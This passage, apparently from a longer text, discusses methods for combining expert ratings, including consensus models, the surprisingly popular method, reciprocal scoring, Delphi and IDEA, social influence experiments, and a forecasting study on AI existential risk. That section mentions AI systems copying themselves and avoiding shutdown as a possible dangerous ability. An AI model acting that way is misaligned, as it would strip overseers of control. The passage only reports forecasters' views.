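One pair of people gives one equation with two unknowns. Three people make three pairs, which is enough to solve for all three competences. Romney and colleagues gave 41 students a test of 40 true-or-false questions on general knowledge, and three of the students can serve as an example. The first and second gave the same answer to 27 questions, the first and third to 25, and the second and third to 34. The three products are therefore 0.35, 0.25 and 0.70. To find the first student's competence, multiply the two products that involve that student and divide by the third:

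*x*² = 0.35 × 0.25 / 0.70 = 0.125, so *x* = 0.35.

The same calculation gives 0.99 for the second student and 0.71 for the third. The three students' real scores, after a correction for guessing, were 0.35, 0.80 and 0.80. Three students and 40 questions are evidently enough to distinguish the weak student from the two strong ones, but not to rank the strong ones. With all 41 students, the estimates for these three were 0.33, 0.78 and 0.74.

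The competences then serve as weights. Someone with a competence of 0.8 answers 90 per cent of true-or-false questions correctly, counting lucky guesses, and someone with a competence of 0.2 answers 60 per cent correctly. If they disagree, there is an 86 per cent chance that the first is right.

The model's estimates of the 41 students' competence correlated at 0.93 with those Romney and colleagues calculated from the answer key. The model got 39 of the 40 answers right. The one wrong answer was that Burton starred in *Spartacus*, which most of the students believed; the star was Kirk Douglas. Even with only four students, two of them weak, it got 37 answers right. If the average competence is 0.7, nine people are enough to settle at least 95 per cent of true-or-false questions with 99 per cent confidence.

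The model includes a check on whether a single set of answers exists. If it does, one underlying pattern should explain most of the agreement between people, and nobody should fit that pattern negatively. In a Guatemalan town, 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious. One pattern accounted for 69 per cent of the variation and the next for only 8 per cent, so the model applied. When 23 people said which diseases need "hot" remedies and which need "cold" ones, the first two patterns accounted for 23 and 20 per cent, and 11 people fitted the first one negatively. Romney and colleagues repeated the check on the other 12 in case they formed a culture of their own, but it failed again. The researchers concluded that the town had no shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies, and so no answer key to estimate.

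### The answer that beats expectations

Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but many people conclude that it is Philadelphia because they know Philadelphia is a large and historic city. A method that relies on agreement will get this question wrong however many people answer, as it did with *Spartacus*.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking people both for their answer to a yes-or-no question and for the percentage of others they think will say Yes. The *surprisingly popular* answer is the one that more people give than the group predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, people who know that it is Harrisburg usually also know that most others don't, so they expect to be in the minority. People who choose Philadelphia expect nearly everyone to agree with them.

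Prelec and colleagues explain why this should work by comparing two possible worlds. Suppose 95 per cent of people would say Yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 67 per cent say Yes even though it isn't. People know both figures but don't know which world they live in, so their predictions of the share saying Yes fall between the two. The real share is 67 per cent, lower than predicted, so No is surprisingly popular.

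They compare this with the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. The two questions can have the same votes and the same levels of confidence and still have opposite answers. These are the results for ideally rational people:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say Yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say Yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say No | 83% | 83% |
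| Share of Yes answers predicted by those who say Yes | 86% | 50% |
| Share of Yes answers predicted by those who say No | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

No formula that uses only votes and confidence could get both questions right, because those figures are identical.

Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular method on 490 items, and it made 21 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. It did especially well with art prices. Professionals know that expensive works are rare, so they hesitate to call any one work expensive. Faced with a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 per cent chance of putting it above $30,000, but the panel's majority vote had only a 10 per cent chance of doing so. The method in effect accepted the higher price if about a quarter of the panel chose it.

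Errors fell by 48 per cent on state capitals but by only 14 per cent on general knowledge. The capitals test was close to ideal for the method because it asked about the largest city in every state, and people often mistake the largest city for the capital, as they do with Philadelphia.

Predicting future events has been a harder test of the method. Lee, Danileiko and Vi tested it on the 2017 National Football League season and reported in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* (2018) that it outperformed every alternative they examined. In a corrigendum, Lee and colleagues later attributed this result to a coding error. The method had picked the winner in 170 of the 256 games, not 174, which was slightly worse than a majority vote of the same people.

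Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three more tests and registered their plans in advance:

| Events | Participants | Majority vote correct | Surprisingly popular answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | everyone | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| 216 football games | best scorers on a knowledge test | 59.0% | 60.2% |
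| 110 US election races | everyone | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 110 US election races | self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| 110 US election races | best scorers on a knowledge test | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games | mostly fans and gamblers | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The method helped among people who had demonstrated their knowledge, but the largest gain in this table is about three percentage points. It did worse among people who only said they were experts. Forecasts on the website FiveThirtyEight beat both methods in all three tests. The gains were probably small because nobody knows who will win next Sunday the way some people know about Harrisburg, so there is less hidden knowledge for the method to find.

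### Forecasting other people's forecasts

Some forecasting questions won't have an answer for decades, and others never will, such as how many people would have died if a government had chosen a different policy. *Reciprocal scoring* gives forecasters a reason to work hard on such questions anyway. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe it as follows:

1. Recruit forecasters with good track records and divide them into two groups that don't communicate.
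2. Ask everyone to predict the median forecast of the other group.
3. Pay each person according to how close they come.

Researching a question carefully is the best way to predict the other group's median only if you expect that group to research it carefully too. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three people forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize if they all give the same number. They could all do serious research and say 500 million, or all say 0 without doing any. Either way, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. Including one forecaster who always does the research can be enough to stop everyone from settling on 0, if the others know that such a person is taking part and expect careful research to lead everyone to the same number.

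Private knowledge is another problem. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language should ignore it if nobody in the other group will have seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large groups that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10 per cent chance of finding the article, there is a 0.5 per cent chance that the whole group misses it.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) describes an experiment that tested the incentive on questions that did have answers. The experiment assigned 1,284 people recruited online to one of three conditions. People who had to predict others' forecasts were about as accurate as people whose pay depended on the real outcomes, and spent as much time on the questions. Both groups were more accurate than people with no incentive to be accurate.

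However, Lehmann points out that these people were predicting a separate team of "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, rather than each other. They probably assumed that such a team would be close to the truth. Two groups of ordinary volunteers would have less reason to trust each other. In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams' medians were fairly similar, but nobody can observe what would have happened under the other policies, so the study shows only that the procedure is practical. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend this procedure for forecasts of threats to humanity's survival, where an answer might arrive too late to reward anyone.

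Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways of rewarding honest answers that nobody can check, and found the evidence for them "sparse and weak". In one experiment, people played a simple game in which they were paid for matching reports. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, and people on a flat fee were more honest. The best-known scheme, Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum", pays people whose answers are more common than the group predicted. But in most studies of it, researchers only told people that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining the scheme. This assurance often made people more honest. For example, people said they would donate 77 per cent of their earnings when the question was hypothetical, 47 per cent when the researchers added the assurance, and 44 per cent when the donation was real. Such results provide little evidence about the effect of the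 payment scheme itself.

Reciprocal scoring can hide disagreement, which for contested ratings is a worse problem than weak evidence. If assessors 4 and 5 expected most people to give country C a 4, they would earn more by also answering 4, and their answers would never show that they disagreed. The "surprisingly popular" method avoids this by collecting people's own answers as well as their predictions.

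### How a minority comes to look incompetent

Dawid and Skene's method and cultural consensus theory both treat agreement as evidence of competence, so they can mistake a legitimate minority for a group of unreliable assessors. The five invented assessors show how this happens. Suppose the platform simplifies their grades by asking whether freedom from political killings is at least "somewhat respected", which means a grade of 2 or higher:

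| Item | Assessors 1, 2 and 3 | Assessors 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | No |
| D | No | No |

The answers no longer reflect differences in strictness, and the assessors now disagree only about C. Fitting Romney and colleagues' equations to these answers gives assessors 1, 2 and 3 a competence of about 0.95, and assessors 4 and 5 a competence of about 0.66. With these weights, the probability that Yes is the right answer for C is more than 99.9 per cent. If the platform had assumed that each assessor is right 80 per cent of the time, this probability would have been 80 per cent.

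So the model assigns near certainty to an answer that only three of the five assessors gave. The only evidence against assessors 4 and 5 is their answer on C, which the model uses first to lower their estimated competence and then to discount that same answer. If they disagreed because only they counted killings by a militia, they would lose influence for noticing an ambiguity in the question.

More data of the same kind wouldn't help. If the five assessors rated 40 countries and disagreed only about C, assessors 4 and 5 would get high competence scores, but the model would still give Yes a probability of over 99 per cent. The check for a single set of answers would not flag a problem either, because one disputed country in 40 hardly affects the overall pattern.

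Romney and colleagues acknowledge that their model works badly when people "know" wrong answers, but they think this is probably a good feature, because a culture in which everyone had their own idiosyncratic view would not be coherent. This is reasonable for their purpose. If nearly everyone in a town believes that measles is contagious, an anthropologist who wants to describe the town's beliefs has found the right answer. But most assessors can be wrong about how many political killings there were.

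McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, object that even the more advanced models of this kind are still designed to find the consensus. Their own model also uses people's predictions of one another's answers, so it can favour a minority answer. Suppose assessors 1, 2 and 3 each predict that 90 per cent of assessors will say Yes for C, and assessors 4 and 5 each predict 80 per cent. The average prediction is 86 per cent, but only 60 per cent say Yes, so No is "surprisingly popular", meaning more common than predicted.

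This would be a good reason to ask assessors 4 and 5 what they know, but not to publish their answer as correct. They may have heard about killings that the others missed, in which case they are probably right. But they would make the same predictions if they counted the militia and realised that most people don't, and then the dispute would still be about what the question means. The surprisingly popular method assumes a single right answer too, and five assessors are very few to use it with.

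### Allowing more than one right answer

Royce Anders and William Batchelder extended cultural consensus theory in 2012 to allow several sets of right answers. Their model sorts people into groups, estimates a separate answer key for each group, and measures each person's competence against their own group's key. In the example, assessors 4 and 5 could form a group whose answer for C is No, and both groups would count as competent. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) likewise describes multiple "ground truths" in subjects such as what makes a good leader, where groups can hold incompatible views.

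*Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) adapted the approach to grades. This version also estimates how each person uses the scale, so in principle it could attribute the one-grade gaps on A, B and D to strictness and the larger gap on C to a different answer key.

But the same people have to disagree in the same way several times before the model can distinguish two schools of thought from two people who happened to make a mistake, so the ratings of C alone aren't enough. Suppose each disputed country has two dissenters among the five assessors. There are ten possible pairs, so if dissent were random, the same pair would dissent on a second disputed country one time in ten, and on both a second and a third one time in a hundred.

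Open platforms rarely have this kind of data. Most of V-Dem's assessors rate a single country. Contributors to the Database of Religious History answer hundreds of questions, but usually about a group nobody else has described. The five entries on Paul's followers come closer to it, but a model might only sort the scholars by which communities they included.

Finding two groups also doesn't show that both are right. The students who believed that Burton starred in *Spartacus* agreed with one another, and if they had shared several such beliefs about films, the model could have given them their own answer key. Someone still has to find out whether a group has a different interpretation or shares wrong information.

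A simpler option is to keep the full distribution of answers. For C, the platform would publish that 60 per cent of assessors chose 4 and 40 per cent chose 1. This needs no groups or competence scores, and works even if every assessor rates only one country. If the platform has good evidence about strictness from other countries or vignettes, it could publish a corrected distribution alongside the original. Researchers who use the data can run their analysis once with the majority's grade and once with the minority's, and see whether their conclusion changes.

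However, a distribution preserves mistakes along with legitimate disagreement. An assessor who clicked the wrong box counts as much as one who spent a week reading court records. The percentages are also very imprecise when there are few assessors. Even if the five were a random sample of all qualified experts, two of them choosing 1 would be compatible with anything from about 5 to 85 per cent of all qualified experts choosing 1. Assessors on an open platform are not a random sample, so the true share could lie outside that range.

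## Giving reasons for a rating and discussing it

The distribution of grades for country C doesn't show which assessors did careful research and which made a slip. If each assessor had supplied a *rationale* (the reasons and sources behind a rating), readers could tell the difference.

Rationales let readers check a rating, for instance by opening the report an assessor relied on. They also let other assessors learn something and revise their own ratings. Finally, they show the organisers which of the six sources of disagreement is involved, and so whether to look for more evidence, reword the question or publish both answers. A list of references is enough for checking a rating, but it explains little about a disagreement, since two people can cite the same report and mean different things by "frequent".

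A useful rationale covers the evidence, the assessor's reading of the question, the weight they gave to each criterion and what would change their mind. In the invented example, assessors 1 and 4 might write this about country C:

| | Assessor 1, who chose 4 | Assessor 4, who chose 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | human rights reports that blame a militia for 30 killings | the same reports, and a leaked payroll from the interior ministry |
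| Reading of the question | a militia counts only if it works for the government | the same |
| Weights | the number of killings matters most | the same |
| What would change the rating | proof that the government pays the militia | proof that the payroll is a forgery |

The two grades are three apart, but the assessors agree about the killings, the question and the criteria. They disagree only because assessor 1 hasn't seen the payroll. Assessor 1 has already said that a genuine payroll would change the rating. Without the last row, an organiser would have to guess whether showing assessor 1 the payroll would make any difference.

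The Database of Religious History has a single open comment box for each answer. The box has room for all of this, but it makes it easy to leave parts out. Separate prompts would probably work better, although they would make the form longer for volunteers.

### Delphi and IDEA

RAND's Delphi technique was an early formal way of letting experts learn from one another without meeting. It usually goes like this:

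1. Each expert answers a questionnaire privately.
2. A coordinator collects the answers, removes the names and prepares a summary.
3. Everyone reads the summary and may change their answer.
4. The coordinator repeats the last two steps until the answers settle down or the planned rounds are over.
5. The result is usually the mean or median of the final answers.

Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or loud participant to dominate, and easier for anyone to back down. The feedback can be a set of individual estimates, a statistic such as the average, or a set of arguments. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cites a study by Rowe, Wright and McColl in which feedback, whether statistics or arguments, improved people's accuracy more than no feedback did.

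Many Delphi panels have treated consensus as the goal. This is risky for a contested rating, because people may converge just because they are tired or assume the majority knows better.

The IDEA protocol keeps Delphi's private rounds but doesn't ask anyone to agree. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, describe these steps:

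1. *Investigate.* Each expert studies the question alone, then gives a lower limit, an upper limit, a best estimate and their confidence that the truth lies between the limits.
2. The organisers show each group its members' answers and comments, under code names.
3. *Discuss.* A facilitator asks people with unusually high or low answers to explain them. The group clears up what the question means and looks for evidence against its first answers.
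4. *Estimate.* Each expert privately gives a second answer, which may be the same as the first.
5. *Aggregate.* The organisers combine the second answers with a formula, usually an average.

Experts choose their own level of confidence because earlier research found that this makes them less overconfident. To make the ranges comparable, the organisers then stretch or shrink each one to 80 per cent confidence:

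new lower limit = best estimate − (best estimate − lower limit) × 80 / stated confidence

The upper limit works the same way. If an expert's best estimate is 10 and they are 60 per cent sure the truth lies between 4 and 16, each side of the range grows by a third, to give a new range of 2 to 18. The expert sees this range before the second round and can change it if it looks wrong.

The discussion is meant to give everyone the same understanding of the words and access to the same evidence. Any remaining disagreement goes into the final average. The organisers have the private answers from before and after the discussion, so they can see how much of the original disagreement it removed.

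In *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, Marcoci, Vercammen and colleagues (2022) propose that journal reviewers write down their reasons before seeing anyone else's, then question one another. Reading the exchange would help editors distinguish trivial differences of opinion from fundamental ones. They acknowledge that they don't know whether the benefits found elsewhere would carry over to peer review. The benefits may not, since the scores of the two NeurIPS committees in 2021 were hardly more alike after discussion than before.

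Hemming and colleagues write that structured protocols of this kind are limited to facts, expressed as numbers and probabilities. People have also used IDEA for questions with no answer key. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020), 38 participants looked for developments in bioengineering that were new, plausible and likely to matter. They gave each of 83 candidates a score out of 1,000, then discussed a shortlist of 41 and scored those again to produce a final list of 20. The list was published without a ranking to avoid giving a false sense of precision. This was wise because each score combined likelihood, impact and novelty, which participants may have weighted differently.

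### Starfish on the Great Barrier Reef

Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef in Australia, such as how warm the air would be on a certain island and how many starfish would be counted by divers. Monitoring programmes would supply the answers within months. The researchers emailed 305 people, of whom 76 answered the first round and 58 also completed the second. They randomly assigned participants to eight groups, which discussed the questions by email for ten days. They had to drop one question, on stranded turtles, because the data collection method changed.

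The error score in the table runs from 0, which is perfect, to about 0.3:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Typical individual's error | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Typical group's error | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Share of true answers inside a typical group's 80 per cent ranges | 69% | 77% |

Discussion helped, but the average of a typical group's answers before discussion was better than a typical individual's answer after it.

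People were also reluctant to change their minds, and typically revised their best estimate on only three of the 13 questions. When they did, the new estimate was better about two thirds of the time. Changes to the groups' averages were usually small, and only 52 per cent of them were improvements.

The comments show why some participants revised their estimates. One question asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would see, on average, in a two-minute tow along Rib Reef. The answer was 0.14. Two participants corrected mistakes. One had first written 60, apparently after confusing the starfish with the percentage of coral cover, and changed it to 0.6. The other had thought the reef was nearer to a different town, and lowered their best guess to 4. A third participant supplied evidence that others could use, explaining why the count would probably rise from the previous year's 0.05,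 but by no more than ten times. Hemming and colleagues attribute the largest improvements mainly to clearing up ambiguous wording.

The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from giving people a second look at their own answers. People who dropped out after the first round had been about as accurate in that round as those who stayed, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from weaker participants leaving.

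### What people write about replications

Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, examined the reasons more closely. Their workshop produced the replication forecasts in Hanea and colleagues' comparison of 21 rules. The 25 participants worked in five groups over two days. For each of the 25 findings, they had about 15 minutes to read and give a probability that it would replicate, then about 15 more to discuss it face to face before giving a second probability in private.

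The average forecast was on the right side of 50 per cent for 84 per cent of the findings, about as good as the best results from prediction markets on similar sets. The 25 people made 625 individual judgments in each round. After discussion,

- 254 had moved closer to the right answer, by 13 percentage points on average
- 121 had moved further away, by 11 points on average
- 250 had not changed.

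Discussion made people more accurate overall, but about a third of the changes were for the worse. Twenty of the 25 participants had a better average score in the second round. This study had no control group either. The replications had already taken place, so the organisers left out findings that the media had covered and asked anyone who knew an outcome to stay out of the discussion, but a few comments still suggested prior knowledge.

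Some participants wrote that they had misunderstood the study until the discussion. One had not noticed that the reported sample size didn't match the statistics, and lowered their forecast from 70 to 50 per cent. Others changed their forecasts because someone else seemed to know more. Deferring to someone else can be sensible, but it gives a later reader nothing to check, and two matching ratings may rest on one person's knowledge.

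Three analysts sorted the comments by the kind of reason they contained, such as sample size, plausibility or the reputation of the field. People who gave a wider range of reasons tended to forecast better, but the link was weak, with variety accounting for about 17 per cent of the variation in first-round accuracy among the 25 participants. Wintle and colleagues present the link as something to explore further. Comments were short, typically 22 words on the main question in the first round. Some good forecasters wrote very little, so a platform that gave more weight to long or varied rationales would risk rewarding people who like writing.

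Counting reasons can also hide disagreement. People who mentioned the size of an effect were more accurate on average, but they drew opposite conclusions from it. One participant was "mostly swayed by how strong the effect is", while another thought an effect was so large that it couldn't be real. A table of reasons would put both under "effect size". Finding out why two ratings differ requires reading what the assessors wrote.

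### Whether discussion only produces conformity

The best-known argument against letting assessors see one another's answers comes from Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, questions such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006. Each student answered each question five times in a private cubicle. Between rounds, students saw nothing for some questions, the group's average for others, and everyone's estimates for the rest. They earned money for being close to the truth, but not for agreeing with others.

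Lorenz and colleagues reported three effects of seeing other people's answers:

- The estimates became much more alike, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate.
- The truth moved towards the edge of the group's range, and sometimes outside it.
- People became more confident.

Someone who consulted such a group would see 12 confident people in close agreement and might not realise that they were all wrong in the same direction.

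However, the same data also contain better news about the individuals. Lorenz and colleagues use an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the estimates

In a simple example, the truth is 220 and two people guess 100 and 300. They see each other's answers and move closer together twice, always by the same amount:

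| Guesses | Squared error of the average | Individuals' average squared error | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 300 | 400 | 10,400 | 10,000 |
| 150 and 250 | 400 | 2,900 | 2,500 |
| 190 and 210 | 400 | 500 | 100 |

The average stays at 200, so it is no more or less accurate than before, but each person's guess is much closer to the truth at the end. An outside observer is worse off, because the final range of 190 to 210 no longer contains the truth. If the variance falls and the error of the average doesn't change, the individuals must have become more accurate. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) notes that Farrell's 2011 reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed this.

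Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola then ran a larger experiment, published in 2017 and included in Becker's dissertation. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a plate of food. Some worked alone, while others belonged to networks of 40, saw the average answer of the people they were connected to, and revised their own answer twice. In *decentralised* networks everyone had the same number of connections, while in *centralised* ones a single person had far more than the rest.

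In the 13 decentralised networks, the spread of answers fell by 43 per cent, much as in Zurich. But the average individual's error fell by 23 per cent, the error of the group's median by 12 per cent and the error of its mean by 10 per cent. In the centralised networks, the outcome depended on the first guess of the person in the middle. The group improved if that guess was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, and got worse if it was on the other side.

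The median can improve simply because people move towards the mean. In questions like these, most people guess too low and a few guess very high, so the mean is above the median and often closer to the truth. The improvement in the mean itself needs another explanation. Becker uses a model in which each person combines their own answer with what they see:

new estimate = *a* × own estimate + (1 − *a*) × average of the others

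The number *a* is the weight a person gives to their own answer. Suppose the truth is 200, one person says 190 with an *a* of 0.9, and another says 300 with an *a* of 0.5. Their new estimates are 201 and 245, and the mean moves from 245 to 223. If the weights are swapped, the new estimates are 245 and 289, and the mean rises to 267, further from the truth. In the experiment, people whose first answers were more accurate changed them less, even after Becker allowed for how far their answers were from their neighbours' answers, so they pulled the group towards the truth.

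Centralisation doesn't explain why Lorenz and colleagues got a different result, since every student in their groups saw the same information and nobody had a special position. Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect the improvement. Lorenz and colleagues did see the group's error fall slightly, mostly when students saw the average. They suspected that this was partly luck, because a few huge guesses had inflated the averages shown to students and pulled the others up from guesses that were too low. For the murder question, the mean of the first guesses was 838, although the true number was 198 and half of the students had guessed 170 or less.

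Centralised groups don't always do worse either. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalysed four experiments, including these two, with 2,885 participants in total. When the first estimates roughly followed a bell curve, groups with decentralised influence had smaller errors. When a few estimates were enormous, centralised influence worked better. An enormous guess can ruin an equally weighted average, but the person at the centre is unlikely to have made it. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had reached a related conclusion with a mathematical model, in which the benefit of social influence depended on the group's initial diversity and accuracy.

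A median or a geometric mean would probably give the same protection from enormous guesses without putting anyone at the centre of the discussion. On V-Dem's five-grade scale the problem hardly arises, because nobody can choose a grade above 4. This is a reason to prefer decentralised discussion for grades, in which everyone sees everyone's reasons and nobody speaks first.

Open websites often show visitors the first assessor's rating before they give their own. The first assessor can then influence every later rating, whether or not they know the most. This is another reason to collect ratings before assessors see one another's.

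Contested ratings pose a further problem. Becker's groups improved because people who were wrong were more willing to change their estimates. People probably have some sense of whether they are guessing at the calories on a plate, but on questions about religion or politics, the most stubborn assessor may be the most committed rather than the best informed. Hemming and colleagues found that participants' ratings of their own expertise did not usefully predict their accuracy on the Great Barrier Reef questions.

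### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute had people with very different forecasts exchange reasons about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A 2022 tournament had found large differences on such risks between subject experts and generalist forecasters. In April and May 2023, the institute followed up with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

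The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which came out in March 2024, describes 22 participants. The 11 "concerned" ones were all experts on the subject. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. For eight weeks they read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical concerned participant 31. Their median forecasts barely moved:

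| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants said that what changes they did make were not due to the arguments they had heard.

With a gap this large, the choice of opinion pool matters far more than the discussion did. If the two final medians get equal weight, a linear pool gives about 10 per cent and the geometric mean of odds gives about 1.7 per cent, and neither figure is close to either group's median.

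Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gap. Their main disagreement isn't about the next few years either. Participants looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Even the answer to this question was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 20.

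The two groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. The institute also asked how likely AI was to cause any of a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or in people's well-being. The concerned group's median was 40 per cent and the sceptics' was 30. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon a bad outcome would come and whether it would be extinction.

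This reflected different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone would be very hard. The concerned participants pointed out that other species have often died out when a more intelligent one arrived, as many large mammals did when humans spread across the world. They were also more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in practice. Vox's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) describes this as a disagreement over which side has the burden of proof.

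This resembles the case of the two forecasters who started from different base rates but interpreted the same scandal in the same way. Eight weeks of discussion didn't reveal whether either group had the wrong starting point. The discussion was still informative because it showed that both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform humans at most economically important mental work by 2100. A reader who knew only the two medians might think that the sceptics didn't expect AI to become very capable.

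The study can't show how often exchanging reasons fails, because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters and all the concerned participants were experts, so differences in profession are hard to separate from differences in opinion. The participants also knew they belonged to opposing groups, which may have made them more reluctant to concede.

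*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is the version published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, and its subtitle refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration". The 2022 tournament has also had a follow-up, though the collaboration has not. According to You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a review in September 2025 found that both experts and superforecasters had greatly underestimated how fast AI would progress. The superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7 per cent to AI benchmark results that then occurred.

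This counts against the assumption, which many of the sceptics relied on, that AI would change slowly. It doesn't show that 20 per cent is the right probability for a catastrophe, because someone can expect rapid progress and still think that people will keep AI under control. The cruxes provide a more direct test. The participants wrote down in advance how particular events before 2030 would change their forecasts, so the institute can ask them again and see whether their forecasts change as they said they would.

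## When a combined rating can be relied on

A platform usually has to combine ratings that still differ, however long the assessors discuss a question. People trust the combined rating mainly because they expect individual errors to cancel out. Some nearly always do, but errors that the assessors share don't, and nobody can tell from the ratings alone which errors are shared.

### The same spread with different results

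As noted in the discussion of the Zurich experiment, the squared error of the mean rating equals the average squared error of the individual ratings minus their variance.

The squared error of the mean rating is never larger than the average squared error of the individual assessors, even if they are biased or have copied from one another. Each assessor's error is the mean's error plus the difference between that assessor's rating and the mean. The mean's error is the same for everyone and the differences average to zero, so the average squared error equals the mean's squared error plus the variance of the ratings, which can't be negative.

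Country C's grades were 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1. Their mean is 2.8 and their variance is 2.16 (dividing by five, the number of ratings, rather than by four as in the calculation of r<sub>wg</sub>).

| If the true grade is | Individuals' average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.20 | 2.16 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 3.60 | 2.16 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 5.40 | 2.16 | 3.24 |

The spread is the same in every row, but the mean is almost right in the first row and off by nearly two grades in the last. If the assessors disagree about whether to count the militia, there may be two true grades, 4 without the militia's killings and 1 with them, and the mean is a poor estimate of either.

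Some researchers take this identity, the *diversity prediction theorem*, as proof that more diverse panels are more accurate. Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, object that changing the variance usually changes the individuals' errors too. Suppose C's true grade is 3 and assessor 5 lowers their grade from 1 to 0. The variance rises from 2.16 to 3.04, but the individuals' average squared error rises more, from 2.20 to 3.20, so the squared error of the mean rises from 0.04 to 0.16.

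They also had students at the University of São Paulo guess three quantities:

| Task | Students | Truth | Mean guess | Error of the mean | Share of students the mean beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a paper strip | 139 | 22.4 cm | 22.0 cm | 1.8% | 85% |
| Sweets in a jar | 105 | 636 | 531 | 16.5% | 70% |
| Pages in a book | 139 | 784 | 561 | 28.4% | 63% |

The same 139 students guessed the length of the strip and the number of pages, so a crowd can be excellent at one task and poor at another.

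Nobre and Fontanari then drew 10,000 random groups of various sizes from the guesses, to see whether groups with a wider spread came closer to the truth. For the sweets, the correlation between spread and error stayed between −0.07 and 0.07. For the paper strip, it ran from 0.28 in groups of 10 to −0.11 in groups of 60. If a wider spread were a useful sign of accuracy, these correlations would be strongly negative. But every group came from the same pool of students, so the test can't show whether including a different kind of person would have helped.

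Larger groups weren't always better either. With the sweets, groups of five did best, with a 14 per cent chance of getting within 5 per cent of the truth. A single random student was more likely to get that close than a group of 20 or more. The average of a large group settles near the wrong number, 531, but a smaller group's average can land close to the truth by chance. With the paper strip, where the students had little bias, larger groups did better.

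Nobre and Fontanari suspect that crowds owe their reputation to selective attention, because people retell the story of Galton's ox and forget the book. A long-running survey is less open to this problem, since nobody picks out the successes. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) used almost 10,000 forecasting rounds from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The crowd beat every one of its members in fewer than 2 per cent of rounds, though this is a harsh standard, because nobody knows beforehand which member will do best. In a later analysis of the same survey, *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022), the combined forecast was typically off by about 20 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for the best individual in each round and 31 per cent for a standard statistical method. The combined forecast was still far less accurate than that of Galton's crowd.

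### Errors that assessors share

If assessors' errors have nothing to do with one another, the average of 100 ratings has a hundredth of the variance of a single rating. Assessors who read the same reports and trained in the same departments will also tend to make the same mistakes. Let *s*² be the variance of one assessor's errors, *r* the correlation between any two assessors' errors, and *n* the number of assessors. Then

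variance of the mean = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*].

Adding assessors shrinks only the second part. With *r* = 0.3, the variance can never fall below 30 per cent of a single assessor's, however many people take part. The table shows how many fully independent assessors would do as well as a panel of a given size:

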